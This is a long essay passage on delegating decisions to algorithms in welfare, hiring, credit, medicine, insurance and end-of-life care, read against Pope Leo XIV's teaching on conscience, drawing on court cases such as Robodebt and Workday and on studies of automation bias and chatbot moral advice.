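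In 2020 the government promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off A$1.751 billion in debts. A first class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The royal commission, under Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The evidence it uncovered helped reopen the settlement, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. The lawyers administering the settlement expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. They will not begin paying people who chose an individual assessment until mid-2028, so someone the department wrongly billed in 2016 may wait twelve years for compensation.

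Holding individuals to account has been harder. The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Neither finding was for charging people money they did not owe. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because their key admissions are not admissible in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

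Robodebt fits much of Leo's account. Ministers presented it as an accurate system for recovering taxpayers' money, and its design reflected a priority, since the planned savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. It differs from his account in that people noticed the injustice and experts could understand the algorithm. Tribunal members could see the mistake in the arithmetic. The harm went on for years because officials who knew of the problem concealed or ignored it, so one could call Robodebt a failure of human conscience as well as a case of delegating it. Delegation mattered because officers who had to read each file would have seen thousands of cases like that of the woman with 13 empty fortnights, and some would presumably have refused to issue the bills.

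The Dutch childcare benefits scandal suggests that having an official review cases may not be enough. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare allowance applications for risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but got no explanation of why the scores were high.

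Much of the harm came from a rule that people had chosen. Parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the whole allowance, which could run to tens of thousands of euros. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld this practice until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the result an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021. The Australian program calculated the debts itself, whereas the Dutch one selected families for scrutiny, and officials and judges then treated them harshly.

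### A hiring tool in court

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours, and the law firm Proskauer notes that several came by email in the middle of the night. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are reportedly Workday customers. The company told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period at issue, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025).

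One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's documents, compares the two lists and shows the employer a grade for the match, such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it off or ignore it. The plaintiffs claim that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, so that it learns to favor similar applicants. Workday denies this and says that its tools assess only qualifications.

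The surviving claim is for disparate impact, which means that a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim of intentional discrimination.

Much of the argument is about who made the decisions. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", but its website advertised that it could cut hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". In 2024 Lin let the case proceed on the theory that employers "delegate traditional hiring functions" to the tools. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) repeats that phrase. Lin saw no meaningful difference, for this purpose, between software and human decision-makers. Otherwise, she reasoned, a vendor would escape liability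 when an employer used its program for discriminatory screening.

The 2025 order let applicants over 40 join the age claim together, under a standard that Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes as a low bar. More than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 Lin again refused to dismiss most of the claims, and on 14 September the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class action. Workday opposed that request on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

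In its latest filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the case. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, the software may have had little to do with why they weren't hired, since most applications fail however employers read them. But the comparison is crude, because the plaintiffs' declarations would consist mostly of rejections even if a tool lowered older applicants' chances by a tenth.

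Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the company handed over does not include it. The criticism is fair, but it also illustrates Leo's worry about how hard it is to object. An applicant knows only that she did not get the job. To find out whether a program graded her, and whether it grades people her age lower, she needs records she does not have and which may not exist. Even complete data might not settle the dispute, because a tool can be fair on one measure and unfair on another, as with COMPAS.

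### Credit scores and European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

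The word "solely" appears to leave a loophole, since a bank could have an employee approve each refusal and say that a person decided. The EU's data protection authorities partly closed it when they said in guidance that a token gesture does not count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. A harder problem arises when one company calculates the score and another acts on it.

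The EU's Court of Justice faced that problem in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency outlined its method but withheld the weight given to each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it had made no decision, since the bank had refused the loan.

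On 7 December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans almost every time an applicant had a poor score. The judges pointed out that otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the bank would have decided without knowing the reasons for the score, and SCHUFA would know them but deny having made the decision. Lin's reasoning about Workday was similar, although she applied a different law and had only allegations to consider. Both rulings give legal form to Leo's demand for responsibility at every stage.

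The Court of Justice went further in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A credit score is also a kind of reputation, the last item on Leo's list, and few people could correct one without knowing what it was based on.

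The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes most AI systems that screen job applicants, score individuals' creditworthiness or assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. Employers, lenders and agencies must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

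These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Even then, they might well not cover a European Robodebt, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and dividing by 26 is such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR would be more useful, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

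### What human officials and recruiters do

Leo's critics can fairly ask whether people make these decisions any more fairly than algorithms do. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points compared with distinctively white ones, and about a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. Some of these employers may have used screening software, so human recruiters may not account for the whole gap. But researchers had found similar gaps long before such software was common.

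Automation has sometimes reduced discrimination in lending. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examines loans that the US government guaranteed for small businesses during the pandemic. Lenders bore no credit risk, so they had little financial reason to avoid particular borrowers. Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. The researchers attribute this partly to removing human bias and partly to automation making small loans worth processing.

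Machines can also do part of the work and leave the decision to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than interviews with human recruiters, and 17% more people still in the job after a month. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI. This arrangement is compatible with no. 102, since the applicants got a better hearing and a person still judged them.

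The main doubt is whether people keep using their own judgement once a machine makes recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job candidates, with and without simulated AI advice. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Participants in an online experiment have less at stake than recruiters, and the study was too short to show whether deference becomes a habit. Still, they deferred far more than the judges in Wisconsin and Utah, and a recruiter with 300 applications to read is probably more like them than like a judge.

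Delay also harms people, and a family waiting for money may not care whether an official has considered its case personally. Since 2019 Estonia has used its population register to detect births and offer parents family benefits without an application. Conscience seems to add nothing to that decision, because the parents qualify and the payment harms nobody. An agency could automate such approvals and require a person to make every refusal. This would keep most of the speed and let officials concentrate on the people a mistake would hurt, though they would still need a way to catch payments made in error.

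### Whether an appeal is enough

The usual answer to concerns like Leo's is a right of appeal, which addresses a good part of them. In no. 104 he objects to exclusion "without the possibility of appeal", which suggests he would object less to a system that allowed appeals. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that wherever the government automates decisions, it should provide a clear path to review, explain the process in plain language, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions.

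But Robodebt's victims already had a right of appeal, and the tribunal sometimes ruled for them. The right was of little use to people who never got the letter or who paid because they could not find their payslips. Those who appeal are likely to be the most confident and best informed, so an agency that looks only at appeals will underestimate its mistakes. When it quietly settles the cases it loses, as the Australian department did, everyone else keeps receiving the same wrong bills. The audit body is the more important reform because an auditor can look for errors among people who have not complained.

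An appeal also comes after the decision. This may not matter much in an ordinary case, since a bank can reconsider a refused loan within days. It matters more if a family has no money for food in the meantime or the employer has given the job to someone else. Leo's argument about conscience applies to the original refusal too, which no human reviews unless the person appeals.

Having a person judge every refusal would be expensive, but perhaps less so than employers assume. According to a Workday witness whom the plaintiffs cite, people submitted 356 million applications through its recruiting system in 2024, and employers made 27 million offers. Giving ten minutes to each of the other 329 million would take about 55 million hours, or the work of some 30,000 people for a year. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so that averages between two and three employees each. Large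 employers would need many more, and ten minutes of a tired recruiter's attention may not help an applicant much. For most jobs, a sound tool, honest auditing and a person who reads the borderline cases would probably serve applicants better. But the case for requiring an official to decide is strong when the decision would cut off a family's income.

Appeals do little to meet another of Leo's demands, in no. 109, that communities be able to make choices and corrections themselves rather than merely oversee a system after others have set its standards. The department consulted no outside welfare groups when it designed Robodebt. The royal commission recommended that governments consult the main advocacy bodies before changing the social security system, which would at least bring in people who know how irregular a casual worker's earnings are. Officials would also have to listen to them.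 The Australian Council of Social Service explained the averaging error to the responsible minister in December 2016, but the government kept using averages for almost three more years.

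## Medical treatment, insurance cover and the end of life

The broadest rule against delegation in these Vatican texts concerns medicine. In no. 74 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican departments wrote that decisions about a patient's treatment "must always remain with the human person and should never be delegated to AI". As worded, this rule covers even the choice between two antibiotics, whereas Leo XIV's later prohibition in no. 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas* covers lethal and irreversible decisions. The departments base the rule on the accountability of doctors, who must use all their skill to make ethical choices for their patients and need their patients' informed consent.

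Taken literally, the rule would forbid automated insulin pumps, which many diabetics rely on. These pumps read a glucose sensor and adjust the dose every few minutes without anyone approving each change. The departments can hardly have meant to forbid them. It makes more sense to say that the patient and her doctor decide when they choose the pump and set its target, and that the pump carries out their decision. A commander who launches an autonomous drone can also say that it carries out his decision, but his case is much weaker. The diabetic agreed to the pump and can correct a slightly wrong dose an hour later, whereas the people in a tank that the drone strikes agreed to nothing, and their deaths can't be reversed.

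The neighbouring paragraphs of *Antiqua et Nova* are more favourable to AI. The departments expect it to help with diagnosis, offer new treatments and bring good care to isolated people. They object to AI that replaces the relationship between patients and staff, because this would worsen the loneliness that often comes with illness. They also fear a "medicine for the rich", in which wealthy people receive personalised prevention while others struggle to get any care.

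Leo has maintained this position. In *Audience with representatives of the “Confederación Médica Latino-iberoamericana y del Caribe”* (Leo XIV, 2025), he told Latin American doctors that AI "can and should be a great help" in clinical care, but that nothing can replace the doctor and an algorithm is no substitute for "a gesture of closeness or a word of consolation". A month later, he wrote to a Vatican congress on AI and medicine that the profession can "never be reduced merely to solving a problem" and that technology must not detract from the personal relationship between patients and those who care for them (Leo XIV, 2025, *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV*). Three leaders in Catholic health care told Catholic Health World that the encyclical makes only a couple of short references to their field.

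Most patients would want a person to console them. It is harder to say who should diagnose them when a machine is better at it, and the answer depends partly on what doctors do with its advice.

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers studying pilots first described automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

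*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this on 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Ten correct suggestions were apparently enough to make specialists defer to wrong ones, although they would probably soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong about 30% of the time.

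Training does not seem to solve the problem. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the doctors and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half. About 70% of the participants looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

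| | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages understate the effect, because half of the second group's cases contained no errors. If the three altered cases account for the whole unadjusted gap in first-choice diagnoses, the doctors did about 29 points worse on those cases. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none, but a simulated study of 223 health professionals suggests that it is. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that correct AI advice helped them greatly, while wrong advice left them less accurate than they had been on their own. It also reports that people defer more when a recommendation is hard to check,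 and that showing them the AI's reasons does not reliably help.

Doctors' deference to AI is easy to overestimate, as a Spanish experiment from September 2026 shows. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, about half of them with an AI assistant listening and suggesting diagnoses on screen. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time. In the other consultations, where the software ran unseen, doctors still matched its mistakes 38.8% of the time. Much of the apparent deference was therefore doctors and software making the same errors on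 misleading cases. The remaining 17-point difference could be due to chance, and one of the authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

Real screening programmes give a better idea of whether AI helps more than it harms. In Sweden's MASAI trial of more than 105,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 29% more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, with 44% fewer readings. The women were better off even though automation bias presumably affected some of those readings.

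None of these studies followed doctors long enough to see a habit form. A 2025 study of colonoscopy at four Polish centres, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, came closer. They looked at examinations that doctors did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a change in the mix of patients may explain part of the fall. If AI caused the fall, doctors lost some skill within months of getting a tool that helped them, which is roughly what Collins predicted would happen to moral judgment. But spotting a polyp is a visual skill, and conscience may not weaken in the same way.

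### What a doctor's judgment adds

AI has meanwhile become very good at diagnosis. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) compared a preview of OpenAI's o1 language model with physicians. *Science* published the final version in April 2026. The model worked from the written records of real emergency patients, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real-world ER patients in a new study*. Physicians graded all the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. The medical reference service epocrates reports that in 76 cases the model was right or nearly right at triage 67.1% of the time, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the attending physicians. Its lead was largest at that first stage, when the least information was available.

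That model is two years old. In October, Microsoft announced a system that simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

Doctors with access to such a model do not necessarily perform as well as the model does alone. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. Some of the doctors evidently saw a better answer and kept their own. Doctors can therefore trust a machine too little as well as too much, and telling them to be more sceptical would make them more likely to trust it too little.

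Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the *Science* study tested second opinions on paper, rather than real-time decisions or patient management. Somebody had already examined the patient and chosen what to write down. A nurse who notices that a man has gone grey and stopped joking gives the model information to use. This contribution matters, but it will probably shrink as AI systems gain cameras and microphones.

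A diagnosis is a factual claim, and a doctor's conscience does not make her more likely to be right about whether a patient has pneumonia. Conscience requires her to find the best answer available, which will increasingly mean consulting an AI system. The choice of treatment, however, also depends on what the patient values. Suppose a man of 78 has a slow-growing prostate cancer. Surgery might lengthen his life slightly, but it might also leave him incontinent. An AI system can estimate both probabilities better than his surgeon can, but whether surgery is worth the risk depends on what he wants from the years he has left.

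The patient's judgment matters most here. No. 74 reserves the decision for "the human person" without specifying which person, so a patient who consults an excellent AI system and then decides for himself arguably satisfies it. The Vatican would still object, under no. 73, to leaving him alone with the machine. A good doctor may notice that he is agreeing to surgery mainly to please his daughter. The doctor can also refuse to operate if she thinks it would do more harm than good, and the patient can hold her accountable for what she does. These seem better reasons for keeping a doctor than the hope that she will catch the machine's mistakes, since the trials suggest that doctors often miss them.

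Having to think before an AI tool checks her work may help a clinician keep her own judgment. Kim (2026), in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, describes a tool tested in Nairobi clinics that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits to clinics run by Penda Health, Robert Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with such a tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, though their patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better.

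### Software that approves and refuses care

An insurer may refuse to pay for a treatment that a patient and her doctor have agreed on. Leo XIV (2025), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, warned health managers that people can manipulate AI for economic or political reasons, so that it sorts patients "according to the treatments they need and their cost" and turns them into data. No. 75 of *Antiqua et Nova* rejects using AI to decide who gets treatment on a "predominantly" economic basis. "Predominantly" leaves some room for considering cost, which is necessary because every health system has a budget.

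American insurers often require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must ask for approval before treating the patient. Software compares the request with the insurer's criteria and can approve it within seconds if it meets them. It sends other requests to a nurse or doctor, sometimes with a recommendation. Other programs predict how much care a patient will need, and the insurer plans its payments around the prediction.

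The best-known program of the second kind is nH Predict, from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It compares an older patient leaving hospital with records of about six million others and estimates how many days the patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In *Denied by AI* (2023), Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT described the case of Frances Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder. The program predicted that she would need 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying, although nursing home notes showed that she was in severe pain and could not dress herself. More than a year later, a judge found that she was owed thousands of dollars.

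Even a perfectly calibrated prediction of recovery time would be a bad reason for an insurer to stop paying on a particular day. If half of all similar patients recover by day 17, an insurer that stops paying for everyone that day will cut off the half who need longer. Robodebt involved a related mistake, because it treated a person's average income as her income in each fortnight. Recovery estimates are useful for planning how many beds a region needs, and they can prompt a nurse to visit a patient on day 15 to check on progress.

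Families of UnitedHealth customers sued the company in Minnesota in November 2023. One was the family of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to override doctors, that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. The 90% figure may not hold for those who didn't appeal, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions.

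In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the breach of contract claim and a related good-faith claim go ahead. The insurance documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so a court can consider whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without questioning Medicare's rules. The remaining dispute is, in effect, about whether people or a program made the decisions. The ruling moved the case on to the exchange of evidence and did not decide whether the allegations are true.

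People may have made these coverage decisions under pressure. Ross and Herman reported in a later article that managers at naviHealth told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm predicted. For a 17-day stay, that is a margin of about four hours. An employee with such a target makes every decision herself but has almost no freedom to disagree with the algorithm, so her conscience is of little use to the patient. In February 2024, Medicare told insurers that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending coverage, and that they must consider the individual's condition.

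The US government has since adopted similar technology. Traditional Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65, used to require prior authorisation for very few services. In January 2026 it began WISeR (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model), a six-year trial in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators. Software may approve a request, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one.

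Medicare has a fair argument for the trial, since useless operations harm patients as well as taxpayers. The weak point is that the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for treatments. Medicare says it will audit them and take the quality of their decisions into account, but a clinician who refuses a request still works for a firm that profits from refusals. This incentive is closer to what Leo warned the health managers about than anything in the software.

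California law requires the same division of labour. The Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional may do so, after considering the patient's history and the recommendation of the doctor who requested the care. The Act does not cover everyone in the state, because federal law governs Medicare Advantage plans and the plans that many large employers fund themselves.

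The Act sets no minimum time for a review, and another insurer's record suggests that this matters. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of a program that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The intelligence officer who reviewed names from Lavender spent 20 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting software, that it did not use AI, and that it applied to routine tests patients had already had. A law that requires a clinician to decide protects patients only if she has time to read the file and can approve requests without displeasing her employer.

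### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

Many people near death, unlike patients in most insurance disputes, can't say what they want. If a woman is unconscious after a stroke and left no instructions, doctors usually ask her family what she would have chosen. Ethicists call this substituted judgment, and its purpose is to base her treatment on her own values.

Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006). The studies asked patients what they would want in imagined medical situations, and asked relatives or other chosen representatives to guess the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and representatives, the guesses were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the representative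 or when the two had discussed the subject beforehand.

In 2007 the same researchers proposed using a statistical prediction instead. Wendler and the bioethicist Annette Rid later developed the idea under the name "patient preference predictor". It would work roughly as follows:

1. Researchers ask a large number of people which treatments they would want in various conditions, and record facts about them such as age, sex and religion.
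2. A model learns how the answers vary with those facts.
3. When a patient cannot speak, her doctors enter her details and her prognosis.
4. The model returns a probability, for example that 74% of people like her would refuse a ventilator.

The 2007 paper tested a much cruder method, a single rule for everyone. Under this rule, people are predicted to want treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise not to want it. The rule used no information about the individual patient, yet it predicted people's answers about 78% of the time, as did their relatives on the same questions. The relatives' figure is higher than 68% because the questions were different, so the results do not show that the rule beats families by ten points.

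In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more ambitious way to predict what a patient would choose. They would train a language model on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, and on her past medical choices. The model might detect that she feared dependence more than death. But nobody can check its answer with an unconscious patient. Researchers have to test any predictor against what healthier people say they would want if they were ill, and some people change their minds when they become ill.

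The case for a predictor is that it would respect the patient. If she would have refused the ventilator, her son wrongs her by insisting on it, however much he loves her. He may be guessing from his own wishes or be unable to let her go. A prediction might also ease the distress of deciding, by reassuring relatives that they had not simply imposed their own preferences. In a 2011 review of 40 studies, Wendler and Rid found that at least a third of those who made such decisions for others suffered emotionally, often for months and sometimes for years.

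Critics reply that respecting a patient involves more than matching her preference. The philosopher Stephen John has questioned whether sorting a patient into a statistical category treats her as someone who makes her own choices. A woman who spent her life disagreeing with people of her age and religion might well resent doctors who let her die because most of those people would have wanted to die. Earp's version largely avoids this problem because the evidence would come from the patient's own life.

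Another difficulty is that many patients do not want accuracy above everything. Christina Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked seriously ill and elderly patients in two large American studies whether doctors should follow their stated wishes about resuscitation or let their family and physician decide. More than 70% in each study preferred to leave the decision to their family and physician. They presumably knew that their relatives might choose differently, but they trusted them to decide anyway. A hospital that followed a predictor instead would override one of the few wishes these patients had expressed.

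Nor does a probability settle what to do. Let *p* be the probability that the patient would refuse treatment, *D* the harm of letting her die when she wanted to live, and *U* the harm of treating her against her will. Stopping does less expected harm than continuing only if

p > D / (D + U)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, any prediction above 50% is enough to stop treatment. If wrongly letting her die is four times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 80%, and a prediction of 74% means that treatment should go on. A better model would estimate *p* more accurately, but someone would still have to make a moral judgment, like the merciful judge's decision to accept a risk, about how much worse one mistake is than the other for this patient, who may be in pain.

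Catholic teaching gives the decision to particular people. According to no. 2278 of the Catechism, patients may refuse treatment that is burdensome or out of proportion to the expected result. If they cannot decide, those legally entitled to act for them should do so, always respecting the patient's "reasonable will and legitimate interests". A predictor supplies evidence about the patient's will but does not establish whether that will is reasonable or what her interests are. When her daughter tells the doctors to stop, she is acting for her mother, and she will have to live with the decision and may have to explain it to her brothers. On the Catholic account of conscience as an act, the prediction can inform the daughter's decision but cannot make it for her.

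Leo has come close to this subject once, in June, when he told a foundation that works with people with Down syndrome that a physician should never be allowed to decide about the life of an embryo or an elderly person "on the basis of laboratory algorithms" (Leo XIV (2026), in *Audience with the members of the “Fondation Jérôme Lejeune”*). The Hungarian report of his September talk was wrong about that talk, but he had linked algorithms with offences against life three months earlier. In June he was talking about selecting people for death because of their disability or usefulness. He would condemn that whether or not a doctor used an algorithm, and the Church distinguishes it from letting a dying woman refuse a ventilator. So the remark does not rule out a predictor that helps a family, though it would count against a hospital that ended treatment based on a score.

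The hardest case for the Catholic position is a patient with no family. The decision then often falls to a doctor or court-appointed guardian who has never spoken to her and may be worse than a model at predicting her wishes. Such a guardian would be foolish to ignore the model's prediction. If the patient has a daughter, the experiments on automation bias suggest asking her what her mother cared about before showing her the prediction. The daughter is exhausted and afraid of choosing wrongly, so she is probably even more likely than a radiologist to accept the model's output.

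## Asking a chatbot what is right

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague, or whether she owes her sister an apology, is asking about her own conduct, whereas a judge or claims officer who delegates a decision is usually deciding about somebody else. Even the narrow reading of Leo XIV's September warning therefore covers the person asking the chatbot. She can also ask again the next day, in private and with little effort or expense. If people are getting used to delegating decisions of conscience, the habit should appear first in personal questions like these.

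Many people ask chatbots for personal advice, though surveys rarely count moral questions separately. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having serious conversations with an AI instead of a person, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. Pew Research Center asked a somewhat different question and found that 12% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*.

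Such conversations are a small part of chatbot use. In a 2025 study of ChatGPT messages, the economist Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, classed only 1.9% as about relationships or personal reflection. But users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by then, so 1.9% is nearly 50 million a day.

### How good the advice is

The psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 Americans rated advice on 50 of these dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's answers as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The researchers did not tell them that a machine had written some of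 the advice, though many guessed. In another study, with 501 raters, an older model's explanations of moral judgments scored slightly above those of ordinary people.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected, in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, that people reading quickly for pay may dislike an answer that Appiah considered long and earnestly. The objection is serious because good moral advice is often unwelcome. Style may also explain part of the appeal. GPT-4o used more positive and more moral language than Appiah, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that wording explains ChatGPT's high ratings in an earlier comparison with undergraduates.

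Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, dealt with some of these problems. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would matter less, and used 20 dilemmas published after the model's release. Their judges included members of the public, MBA students, and a panel of academics and clergy. Judges who saw both answers without knowing who wrote them preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The academics and clergy preferred it 55.5% of the time, but that panel was too small to distinguish this result from an even split.

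None of this shows that the advice was right. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models and point out that most check whether a model matches human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. People with real questions often leave out relevant facts, which a wise friend would ask for. Still, the models in these studies are now old, and even they gave advice that clergy found useful. In *Meet your new medical ethicist* (2025), the medical ethicist and barrister Daniel Sokol calls ChatGPT "a credible ethics adviser" for doctors but recommends a second opinion from a human on important matters. Concern about the quality of the advice is therefore a weak reason for telling people not to ask a chatbot what is right.

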